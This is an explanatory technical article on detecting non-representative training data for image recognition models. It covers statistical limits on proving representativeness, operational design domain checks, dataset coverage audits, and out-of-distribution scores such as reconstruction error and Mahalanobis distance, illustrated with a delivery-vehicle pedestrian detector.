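# Checking new images against the training distribution to detect a non-representative dataset

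## Why a set of training images cannot be shown to be representative in advance

An image recognition model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns an answer about it, such as the name of an object or the position of a pedestrian. To build one, developers collect pictures, attach the correct answer (the label) to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Because the model's behavior comes from this training rather than from handwritten rules, what it can do depends heavily on which pictures the developers used.

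Checking new images against the training distribution means comparing the images a model receives in use with those it was trained on, to find gaps in the training set. Engineers would rather rule out gaps before deployment by proving that the set is representative, but for most image tasks they cannot, partly for statistical reasons and partly because of how people collect images.

Suppose a company builds a camera model to detect pedestrians for a small delivery vehicle. The vehicle is meant to drive on town streets, day and night, in any weather except snow, but the developers took most of their pictures on bright working days because that is when they had drivers.

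### What "representative" means

The target population is all the images that the deployed model could receive, weighted by how often they occur, and it is enormous. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, consider colour pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. The number of possible pixel arrays has more than six million digits. Nearly all of these arrays are noise, but a very conservative lower bound on the number of pictures a camera could capture is 10⁴⁰⁰. Even if a task had only 10²⁰ possible images, a dataset of a billion would hold one in every hundred billion of them.

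The training images can be regarded as draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. This is an idealisation, since the developers have only a finite list of files. It describes the images they would get if the same people kept collecting in the same way, which for the delivery vehicle means a great many sunny streets. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) at Bosch, a car supplier, argue that a gap will always remain between collected data and real operating conditions, because the variety of an open road is practically infinite and its rare events can matter as much for safety as the common ones.

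"Representative" has at least two conflicting meanings. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish a sample that mirrors the population's proportions from one that covers its variety. They read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two large conferences in 2021. Of these, 93 appealed to coverage, 25 appealed to matching proportions, and 12 simply asserted that their data were representative.

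Suppose one street image in a thousand shows thick fog. A set of 10,000 images in true proportions then contains about ten foggy ones, which is probably too few to learn from. The developers can add 500 more, but the average accuracy over the enlarged set then no longer equals the average accuracy in the street. Some researchers want equal numbers from every subgroup of users, which *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) classes as a kind of coverage. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, define bias as a mismatch between the training data and the true distribution, but accept that developers may need to distort the proportions deliberately to include special cases. A workable definition is therefore that a dataset is representative if it covers the conditions in the target population in proportions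 that suit its stated purpose, which means the term has no definite meaning until a purpose is stated.

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Researchers distinguish two kinds of shift. Covariate shift is a change in how images look that doesn't affect their correct labels. For example, a pedestrian under a street lamp should still be labelled a pedestrian. Semantic shift is a change in what images show. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets because the datasets are older than the scooters. A model trained on such a dataset would generally label the rider a pedestrian.

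If a training set contains mostly daylight pictures and 2% show night streets, a single new night picture is unusual but still consistent with the training set. If 40% of the pictures delivered in a week show night streets, that week's pictures as a whole come from a different distribution, even though no single picture would look out of place in the training set. This kind of difference is only visible in groups of images.

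### The sampling argument

Image datasets are almost never random samples of the target population. If they were, most of the difficulty would disappear, because statisticians know how to generalise from a random sample and attach an error bar to the result. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, dataset creators usually choose a list of classes, often fix a number of images for each, fill the quotas from search engines or with their own cameras, and then label the results. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. It gives reliable answers only under assumptions that are hard to check, for instance that selection within each quota is more or less random, and that the units which never get into a sample resemble those that do. A dataset scraped from the internet, for example, cannot include images that nobody has put online.

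Goldman and Tsotsos then ask how wrong an accuracy figure can be when the test images come from such a process. Let N be the number of images in the target population and n the number in the test set. For each image, let p be 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the image is in the test set and 0 if not. Write ρ for the correlation between R and p over the whole population, and σ² for the variance of p. The mean squared error of the measured accuracy, that is, the average squared distance between it and the true accuracy, is

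MSE = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

where E[ρ²] is the expected value of the squared correlation. The formula comes from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived it from an exact identity which splits the error of any sample average into data quality (ρ), data quantity (the share of the population in the sample) and the difficulty of the problem (σ). The identity is algebra and needs no assumption about how the sample came about.

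Under simple random sampling, E[ρ²] equals 1/(N − 1), so the population size all but cancels and the error falls as n grows, as usual. Under any other selection, ρ may not be tiny, and then N does not cancel. In Goldman and Tsotsos's worked example, the test set contains half of the population and E[ρ²] is 0.01, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, small by the standards of social science. The two middle factors multiply to about 1, so the MSE is σ²/100, the same as for a random sample of only 100 images. Since σ² is at most 1/4, the MSE is at most 1/400, which means a typical error of up to five percentage points.

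In the delivery vehicle example, such a correlation comes from testing only on daylight pictures. Suppose 80% of the target population is daylight images and 20% is night images, and the model is right on 95% of the daylight images and 60% of the night ones. Its true accuracy is 88%, but its accuracy on a daylight-only test set is 95%, and adding more daylight pictures doesn't correct the error. If the population is a trillion images and the test set a million, ρ is roughly 0.0002. Even this small correlation means the million pictures estimate the model's accuracy only about as well as 22 drawn at random.

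Surveys go wrong in the same way and on the same scale. Meng used data on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it to a pollster. With that correlation, an estimate from 2.3 million voters' answers has the same mean squared error as one from a random sample of about 400.

Meng could calculate that figure only because the election had taken place and the true totals were known. Every unit in a sample has R equal to 1, so the sample holds no direct information on how R varies with anything else. If the test images were enough to estimate ρ, the identity would give the actual error, and from it the true accuracy, without any data on the rest of the population. This argument holds regardless of the size of the bias.

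All of this concerns accuracy on a test set, but the question is whether a training set is representative. The two are related because developers commonly split one collection into a training part and a test part. Any streets missing from the collection are then missing from both parts, so a high score on the test part is no evidence about what the training part lacks. Berghoff and colleagues say that test sets in general give only heuristic guarantees of performance on new data.

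### How far the argument reaches

Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that larger datasets will not help and that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation, but parts of this conclusion are too strong.

Their general bound is a worst case. When the sample is less than half of the population, it guarantees only that the MSE does not exceed σ², or about 1/4, whatever the sample size. An error that large requires a test set containing only images the model gets right, drawn from a population in which it gets half of them wrong. Meng, who derived the underlying limits on ρ, remarks that ρ is likely to fall well within them in practice, since otherwise sample results would be essentially useless. The bound therefore shows that the sample cannot rule out an error that large, but not that such an error is likely.

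A modest test set can land well within five points if the selection is mild. Goldman and Tsotsos infer from the half-population example that this accuracy requires sampling at least half the population, which is absurd for 10²⁰ images. Their inference assumes the correlation stays at 0.1 as the sample shrinks, but at small sampling fractions a correlation of 0.1 is either extreme or impossible. By Meng's limits, a 1% sample from an evenly split population cannot have a correlation above about 0.1005, so 0.1 is almost the worst case. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, the limit is about 0.000003. However, the owners of a test set cannot tell from it whether the selection was mild.

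Goldman and Tsotsos have some evidence that selection matters. They cite experiments in which classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections, did much worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled by the original procedure. This shows that accuracy is sensitive to details of collection nobody had thought important, but it does not give a value of ρ for any particular product.

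Some datasets from closed settings are also close to random samples. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves give the example of a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. If X-rays there change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample of that hospital's images. Using it to represent another hospital's images requires the further assumption that both produce the same kind of picture. A working group at the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry makes a related point in the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) about a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms. They all show the same part of the body and were taken with a strict capture and calibration process, so the remaining variation comes mainly from a short list of causes, such as age, genetics and body size, and one can stratify the images by those. No such list exists for a camera on a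 moving vehicle, and the working group thinks a similar approach would be futile there unless the developers severely restrict the conditions of use. Street photographs also consist only of pixels, without the columns that let one compare a table of patients with a census.

A third way round the argument is available once the model is running. *DeepSample* (2024) presents methods for choosing a small number of images from those a model may receive in operation, having people label them, and computing an unbiased estimate of accuracy over the whole pool. The delivery company could do this with its own logs after a few months on the road. Goldman and Tsotsos's mathematics does not rule this out, because the selection from the log is random. However, the estimate comes late, and it covers only streets the company's vehicles have already driven, during the period of the log. Abrecht and colleagues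 list reasons why the next period may differ, including the seasons, ageing sensors and new fashions in clothing.

In an open environment, no calculation on the collected images can establish before deployment that they are representative of the target population. Any argument that they are representative has to draw on knowledge of how the images were selected, and it depends on its assumptions being correct.

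### Three sets of inputs

Since a set of training images cannot be proven representative in advance, the remaining option is to check new images as they arrive. Engineers have three different answers to what a new image should be compared with. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes them as three overlapping regions in the space of all possible inputs.

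The first region is the intended input domain, the written conditions under which the model is meant to work, which in transport is called the operational design domain. The delivery company's sentence about town streets and no snow is a crude version. The second is the training distribution. The third is the model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular model gives acceptable answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, where they argued that a safety monitor should be judged by the wrong answers it stops, whether or not the images that caused them are unusual. Two models trained on the same images have different scopes, and nobody can determine either scope exactly, because that would require the correct answer for every possible image.

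For the delivery vehicle the regions overlap like this:

| Image | In the intended domain? | In the training distribution? | In the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny street, pedestrian found | yes | yes | yes |
| Sunny street, pedestrian missed against a patterned wall | yes | yes | no |
| Street at late dusk, pedestrian found | yes | no | yes |
| Wet street at night, pedestrian missed | yes | no | no |
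| Sunny motorway, left over from an older project | no | yes | either |

The dusk and night rows are gaps in the dataset. In one of them the model still answers correctly, through ordinary generalisation, so a company that watched only for errors would miss that gap. The model gets the patterned wall wrong, although a comparison with the training images would not reveal a gap there. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that the training set often contains images that the trained model gets wrong. Whether the model is right or wrong about an image is therefore only weak evidence of whether the dataset is representative.

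Training data can fall outside the intended domain in practice, as in the motorway row. Developers are supposed to collect data to fit the domain, so Dario and colleagues choose to draw the training distribution wholly inside it, but many of the images they started with fell outside. They took a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images, made for training landing systems, and checked each one against the range of aircraft positions and angles in their written domain. Only 7,868 (about 64%) passed, and they discarded the rest before training.

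The vocabulary is not quite settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for an image that fails to produce, inside the network, the features on which the network's output has been shown to rely. One can test a new image for this without knowing the right answer. Model scope can also mean the images for which the model does in fact give acceptable answers, which such a test can at best approximate.

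### What an alarm can show and silence cannot

Suppose that after the vehicles are deployed, a check flags a series of images of wet streets at night. The vehicle's records confirm that it was in a town with no snow on the ground, so the images belong to the intended domain. The training set turns out to contain no such images. This disproves the claim that the dataset covers its domain, however well the system performs later.

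An alarm does not by itself refute the claim that a dataset is representative. A detector flags some ordinary images, and it may also flag images from outside the domain the dataset was meant to cover. An alarm starts an inquiry that can end in a refutation. The IRT Saint Exupéry working group likewise concludes that nobody can guarantee in advance that a sample of images is representative, but that a deviation of new inputs from the training data signals a risk that it is not, and that some cases of non-representativeness can be detected. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard observe that, for samples in general, dismissing a claim of representativeness is easier than proving one. Their example is a study that compared Twitter users with the US population on geography, gender and race. The proportions did not match, which was enough to dismiss the claim. They add that even a dismissal is limited by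 how well one understands the population.

Suppose the check runs on 3,000 new pictures and flags none. If the pictures are a random draw from the target population, and the detector catches every picture of a kind missing from the training set, then with 95% confidence such pictures make up less than about 0.1% of the population. Even one picture in a thousand adds up to many for a camera that runs all day, and the serious failures may be concentrated among them. The bound also no longer holds once the population changes, for example when fog arrives in November.

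The larger weakness is the condition on the detector. If it has only an even chance of catching any given picture of a missing kind, whatever the kind, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If it cannot detect wet asphalt, there is no bound on wet asphalt. To know which case applies, the company would need the detector's catch rate over everything the training set left out, and measuring that would take a representative sample of what was left out. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) states that developers therefore get no absolute figure for how much an advanced detector of this sort detects, though they can determine how often it raises a false alarm and can rank detectors against each other on chosen datasets.

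## Defining the intended input domain and checking each image against it

Comparing a new image with the intended input domain is the easiest check, because it requires only a written list of conditions and a way to measure each one, not the training images or the network. The conditions must be specific. "Town streets, day and night, in any weather except snow" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether sleet counts as snow, how far away a pedestrian can be, or which camera takes the picture.

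### Writing checkable conditions

Vehicle engineers can start from two standards, the British PAS 1883 (2020) and the international ISO 34503 (2023), both cited in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). For image data, *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) lists what can change a picture: the shape, size and colour of the objects of interest, the lighting and weather, the viewing angle, the distance, anything that blocks the view, and the sensor settings. It also recommends collecting data with equipment as close as possible to that of the final product, because a different resolution can make real images look distorted to the model. The CV-HAZOP checklist in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* has more than 1,000 entries on "visual hazards", which is far too many to write limits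 for, but a team can use it to find conditions it has missed.

Each limit on the world then has to be translated into a limit that a program can test. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked through this for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera. They began with six ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a sideways angle of at most 4 degrees. These ranges and the camera's focal length determine, by projective geometry, where in the image the runway can appear. Weather is harder to translate. They suggest using ranges of brightness and contrast, with a written justification, but brightness is at best a proxy because a dark image can come from nightfall, a railway bridge or a short exposure.

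A first version for the delivery vehicle, with invented limits, could be:

| Condition | Written limit | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Place | public streets in four named towns | satellite position and a map |
| Light | any hour, street lamps on after dark | clock; pixels for the lamps |
| Weather | no snow falling or lying | thermometer and rain sensor; pixels |
| Geometry | camera 1.2 m above the ground, tilted by at most 5° | tilt sensor |
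| Camera | one model, full resolution, exposure under 20 ms | file header |
| Image quality | in focus, lens clean | pixels |
| Scene | ordinary street traffic | none |

The location, tilt and camera settings come from other sensors or from metadata (information stored with each image), and checking them takes simple arithmetic. To detect snow on the ground or a dirty lens, the company usually needs a second image model that estimates the condition from the pixels and makes errors of its own. Old datasets without metadata usually need such a model too. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* uses foundation models (large general-purpose models) to label the conditions in such images, and includes a correction step because the labels are noisy.

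"Ordinary street traffic" cannot be fully specified. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that listing every conceivable driving situation is impossible, and Dario and colleagues point out that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot specify the domain completely.

### Checking one image

A domain check can run its tests in order of increasing computation and stop at the first failure. It first checks the file's format, resolution, colour channels, camera identifier and exposure time. These checks find changes such as a replacement camera with a wider lens. It then checks that the metadata values are within range. A missing value should count as a failure, because otherwise vehicles with broken sensors would pass unexamined.

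The next check is the quality gate, which tests whether the picture is good enough to judge. Clinics that screen people with diabetes use such gates. Staff photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for damage from the disease (diabetic retinopathy), and they call a picture ungradable if it is too poor to assess. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* describes a system in which software checks the quality of each picture and prompts the technician to retake a bad one.

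*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared an AI system with human graders on 686 eyes at a community health centre in Moga, India. The graders found 50 eyes (7.3%) ungradable. The system rejected four of those 50 and no others. Cataracts, which cloud the lens, affected 21 of the 50, and the system accepted all 21.

Rejection rates depend heavily on the equipment. In *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, a clinic programme with one camera model and constant lighting rejected 0.2% of 1,996 pictures. In *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, two graders each rejected about a quarter of the pictures from handheld cameras. Rejection rates also depend on the grader. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader called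 105 pictures ungradable, and another accepted 46 of them. The image-quality limit written into the domain definition is therefore partly a convention.

Rejected images are not a random sample. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, the 7.6% of patients with an ungradable image had a mean age of 72 and were older than those whose screening succeeded. If developers train only on images that passed an input check, their dataset will underrepresent older patients, even though every image in it meets the written conditions. It helps to keep the rejected images and count them by group.

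The last test applies rules from domain knowledge. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier applied such rules to German traffic signs, whose shape and colour the law prescribes. Three networks predict the sign's type, colour and shape, and a logic program checks that the predictions agree. A stop sign, for example, must be a red octagon. Of 1,720 possible combinations, only 43 are valid, one for each type of sign. The rules rejected one unrelated picture that the classifier had classified as a priority road sign with 100% confidence, because the other networks predicted a red square and priority road signs are yellow.

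The rules alone are a coarse filter. They reached an AUROC of 0.86 at detecting images unrelated to traffic signs. AUROC is the chance that a random out-of-distribution image gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one, and guessing gives 0.5. For a yes-or-no test, 0.86 implies that up to 28% of the unrelated images satisfied every rule. The rules also reject in-distribution images when one of the networks makes a mistake. In a similar experiment on photographs of primates, the classifier misclassified 47% of the in-distribution images that the rules rejected, compared with 19% of all in-distribution images.

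### Scope compliance and uncertainty wrappers

A domain check gives a yes or a no, but the measurements behind it are uncertain, and a safety engineer needs to know how much that matters for the model's answer. Kläs and Vollmer proposed in 2018 to divide the uncertainty in an answer by its source, as Kläs (2018) explains in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty*. Model fit is the error that remains under good conditions. Input quality covers the extra error from a blurred or dark picture. Scope compliance is the probability that the current input lies within the application scope the developers had in mind, for instance all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. This application scope corresponds to the intended input domain, not to the model scope. The definition should include the date because Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than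 40 signs in 2017, so a model used only in Germany could still receive inputs outside its scope.

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, implemented the division in a program that surrounds the model and attaches a probability of error to each answer. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe its parts. One part compares facts such as the satellite position with the limits of the domain and estimates the probability that the image is out of scope. Another measures quality factors such as rain, using a rain sensor or a network trained to detect rain. A decision tree, a series of splits on those measurements, then sorts the image into a group. The wrapper takes the group's error rate on a separate calibration set and raises it to an upper bound at a chosen confidence level.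 It then combines this quality-related estimate with the out-of-scope probability.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* shows how much the out-of-scope part can cost. It assumes the worst, namely that the model is always wrong outside its scope. If p is the failure probability within scope and q the probability of being out of scope, the total is at most

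p(1 − q) + q

In its example, a recogniser may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning. With q = 0, the developers can show this at 99.99% confidence if the model misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images. With q = 0.05%, p must stay below about 0.15%, which lowers the permitted misses to roughly 105. Once q exceeds 0.2%, no test result can show that the recogniser meets the limit. Estimating q usually requires some expert judgement, because fleet records alone are not enough to determine it.

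More seriously for this purpose, Gerber and colleagues require the wrapper's calibration set to be representative of the application scope, which is the property in doubt. The estimate may be sound for wet streets by day, which have plenty of calibration images, but a wet street at night gets the error rate of whichever group the tree puts it in, even if that group contained no such images. Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute where the wrapper originated, has also estimated scope compliance with a kind of batch test that uses statistical distances between sets of images.

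### Auditing the training set against the same conditions

The written conditions are useful before any vehicle leaves the depot, because the developers can sort the training images by them and count. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, look for gaps by comparing each subgroup's share of the training data with its share of the intended domain. For the delivery company's 10,000 images, two conditions are enough to expose some:

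| | Dry | Wet | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,100 | 688 | 12 |
| Late dusk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Night | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the nine cells are empty. One of them is wet streets at night, which the domain includes, so the company knows without any alarm that the dataset does not cover its domain. A filled cell is much weaker evidence of coverage, because the 200 dry night pictures may all come from one street on one evening. Cappi and colleagues raise the same concern about runways, where thousands of pictures of a single runway can be too similar to count as independent. The company should therefore count streets as well as pictures.

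*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) audits the distribution of each condition before the combinations of conditions, because adding data to correct the distributions would change the mix of combinations.

The company can fill an empty cell or remove it from the domain. In the runway project, Cappi and colleagues initially restricted the domain to clear daylight because their image generator could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. A second generator later made this restriction unnecessary. Narrowing the domain is legitimate, but excluded conditions such as fog still occur, so the developers have to make sure that the system switches off in them. Under the guidelines that Cappi and colleagues follow, a dataset is representative if it covers the full range of every written condition and each condition has the distribution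 that the developers specified. An audit can establish this, but it is a weaker property than representing the target population, because it concerns only the written conditions, each taken separately.

Adding conditions soon makes the table unmanageable. Each one multiplies the number of cells by the number of values it can take, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of conditions (*Blind-Spot Mass*, 2026). In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues described a pedestrian at a junction by ten conditions, from the time of day to the contrast with the background. This gave 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 once they excluded wet and icy roads without reflections. At 500 pictures for each of the 9,216, the company would need 4.6 million, and the ten conditions do not include clothing.

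Existing datasets can cover very little of such a grid. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that a dataset for aircraft collision avoidance (numerical records, not images) contained 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%. Restricting the grid to physically meaningful and relevant combinations left 76,416, of which the data contained 2,001, or 2.6%. More than two thirds of the combinations in the data were therefore outside the restricted grid.

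Software testers reduce the number of cases they need by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. The junction model has 321 valid pairs. A well-chosen set of 21 test cases covers all of them, while 21 random cases typically missed about 28. The eight scenarios that Gladisch and colleagues already had covered 175. This method works in conventional software because most faults involve only one or two conditions, but it is less clear that neural networks fail the same way. One image per pair is also too few for training, though it may be enough for testing.

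Once new images arrive, the company can skip the full grid and look only at combinations that occur in use. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure for this. Let T be the set of combinations in the new images and S the set in the training images. The share missing from training is

|T \ S| / |T|

where T \ S contains the combinations in T but not in S. Suppose a week of driving includes dry and wet streets by day, dry streets at late dusk, and dry and wet streets at night. Two of these five are absent from the table above, so the share is 40%. The measure ignores frequency, however, and one picture of a wet night counts as much as a thousand.

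### Unusual images inside the domain

An image can pass the domain check even if it resembles no other image in its cell of the table. Suppose the vehicle photographs a man crossing the street with a mattress on his head, on a sunny morning in one of the four towns. The position, hour, weather, tilt, exposure and focus are all within their limits. The image belongs in the fullest cell, but none of the 9,100 other images there shows anything similar. The check is right to pass it, because the company wants its vehicle to stop for the man.

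The company could add a condition for large carried objects, but only after somebody had thought of it, and the new condition would at least double the number of cells. Checks on metadata also miss changes that the metadata doesn't record. When Dario and colleagues blurred and fogged their runway pictures, the recorded aircraft position stayed the same, so their domain check could not detect the change. Kläs recommends monitoring the known boundaries of a domain with thresholds, and suggests novelty detection for boundaries that nobody considered at design time. Novelty detection compares an image with earlier data instead of with a list.

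## Scoring how far one image lies from the training data

To notice that the picture of the man with the mattress is unusual, the delivery company has to compare it with the training images. An OOD score reduces this comparison to one number per image, which should be higher the further the image is from the training data. Many papers instead define a confidence score that is lower for unusual images. Multiplying by −1 converts one into the other.

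The company can interpret this score only by comparing it with the scores of ordinary images. It therefore holds some images back from training as a reference set and scores those. Scoring the training images instead would give too low a range, because the network has adapted to them. In a nearest-neighbour comparison, for instance, each training image lies at distance zero from itself.

A score can be computed from the pixels, the feature vector (the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image internally), or the deployed model's outputs.

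### Scores computed from the image itself

The cheapest scores summarise a picture by a few statistics. For their runway images, Dario and colleagues used brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), the amount of edges, and entropy. The usual formula for entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at grey level i. An evenly grey picture has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. Fog tends to lower both the entropy and the amount of edges, because it squeezes the picture into a narrow band of greys.

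Dario and colleagues measured the four properties on every training image, fitted a beta distribution (a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1) to each, and marked off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. Their monitor flags a new image if any of the four falls in an extreme region. The same curves can give a graded score. If Fⱼ(x) is the share of the fitted curve for property j that lies below the new image's value, then

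s(x) = 1 − 2 minⱼ min(Fⱼ(x), 1 − Fⱼ(x))

is 0 when every property sits at its median and approaches 1 when any of them becomes extreme.

This method needs no neural network or labels, takes almost no computing time, and shows which property caused the alarm. But it treats the properties one at a time, so an image with ordinary brightness and an ordinary amount of edges can pass even if the two never occurred together in training. The beta curve can also fit badly. The delivery company's 9,800 daytime and 200 night pictures probably form two clusters in brightness, but a beta curve has at most one peak between its ends. The four statistics are suited to detecting covariate shift, such as fog, blur or faulty exposure, but are nearly useless for detecting new objects such as the mattress, which hardly changes any of them.

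An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a much shorter code and then rebuilds the image from it. If developers train it only on their own training images, it should rebuild similar images well and strange ones badly. The score is the mean squared error (MSE) between the original x and the rebuilt version x̂,

s(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where d is the number of pixel values. DataEval's *Out of distribution data*, a page in the documentation of a software library for checking datasets, recommends this score for structural faults such as cracks, noise and corrupted files. The developers have to train the autoencoder first, but they also get a map of where the error lies. For the mattress, the map is more useful than the average. If the mattress fills 1% of the picture and the error there is ten times the normal level, the average rises by only 9%.

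Variational autoencoders encode each image as a small probability distribution and score how probable the image is under the whole model. DataEval recommends them for subtler statistical shifts. Data with separate modes, such as day and night pictures, may need a model with several centres in the space of codes.

Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, tested reconstruction error on computer-generated street scenes. They trained on 2,392 dawn images. The test set, taken from two other video sequences, had 1,775 dawn images and 13,921 in other conditions such as fog, rain, night and winter. They expressed the error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), which falls as the error grows. Most of the dawn images scored between 18 and 22 decibels, and most of the others between 13 and 20, so a single image at 19 decibels could belong to either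 group. Averages over 50 successive images, or ten seconds of driving, separated the groups completely.

Their autoencoder reused a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They froze that network and trained only a second output branch to rebuild the image from the network's internal features. This saves computation but ties the score to the deployed model. Even so, the score did not measure whether the model was right. Among the images from other conditions, the model's accuracy fell slightly as the reconstruction improved.

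The score closest to the idea of a training distribution is the likelihood under a generative model. Such a model estimates the probability density p(x) of the training images, and the score is −log p(x). One type, the normalizing flow, is a reversible network g that maps images to points of a standard normal distribution. Its density is

log p(x) = log N(g(x); 0, I) + log |det J(x)|

where N(·; 0, I) is the standard normal density and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g at x. The last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x. It is usually the most expensive of the pixel-based scores, because the company has to train a model of whole street scenes, which is harder than training one to find pedestrians in them.

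Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that even a perfect density would not answer the question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is out-of-distribution are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

and the numerator describes the unknown images, about which the training data contain no information. They illustrate this with a single variable. Suppose ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the OOD data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance, and the score is −log p(x) under a fitted normal distribution with mean μ. The correct model has μ = 0 and reaches an AUROC of about 0.86. As μ goes to minus infinity the model becomes absurd, yet its AUROC rises to 0.92.

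The absurd model does better only because the OOD data lie to the right. If they had a mean of −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the correct model's would still be 0.86. A company that doesn't know where its gaps are has no reason to skew the model in either direction, so the accurate density is still a sensible default. Li and colleagues also point out that a density depends on the coordinates. Storing the same photographs with logarithmic brightness values would change their densities and could change how the images rank, although the ratio above would stay the same.

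### Distances between feature vectors

Distances between a trained network's feature vectors reflect the content of images more closely than distances between pixels do. For example, two photographs of the same pedestrian taken one step apart differ in most of their pixels but have similar feature vectors. The vector usually comes from the last layer before the output, and has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a common image network.

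Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the feature vectors of each class. They pass every training image through the network and compute the mean μ_c of each class c. They then compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which records how far the features spread around their class means and how they vary with one another. The score of a new image with feature vector f(x) is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest mean:

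s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

With one class and two uncorrelated features, Σ⁻¹ divides the squared deviation in each feature by that feature's variance. If the mean is (0, 0) and the variances are 4 and 1, the squared distance of a point (a, b) is a²/4 + b², which gives 4 for (4, 0) and 16 for (0, 4). Both points are four units from the mean, but (4, 0) is only two standard deviations away, because the training data vary more in that direction, while (0, 4) is four standard deviations away. If the features are Gaussian, about 14% of ordinary images have a larger distance by this measure than (4, 0), and about 0.03% have a larger distance than (0, 4).

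Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean works about as well as using the network's usual output. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes this as support for the assumption that features are Gaussian. But in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a formal test of normality to the feature vectors of each class, and the test rejected the assumption.

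The covariance matrix often has no inverse, for instance because some features are exact combinations of others. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the pseudo-inverse is then used instead. The pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to directions in which the training features never varied, so the score misses a new image that differs from the training data only in such a direction.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with pictures of house numbers as the OOD images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the plain score also accepted 45% of the house numbers, a share known as FPR95 (lower is better). The classifier's own confidence had an FPR95 of 68%. Shifting each image slightly in the direction that reduces its distance and combining the distances from several layers together cut the plain score's FPR95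 to 4%. Setting the layer weights usually takes examples of OOD images, which a company looking for unknown gaps doesn't have. However, Lee and colleagues report that they could tune the method on training data alone without losing much.

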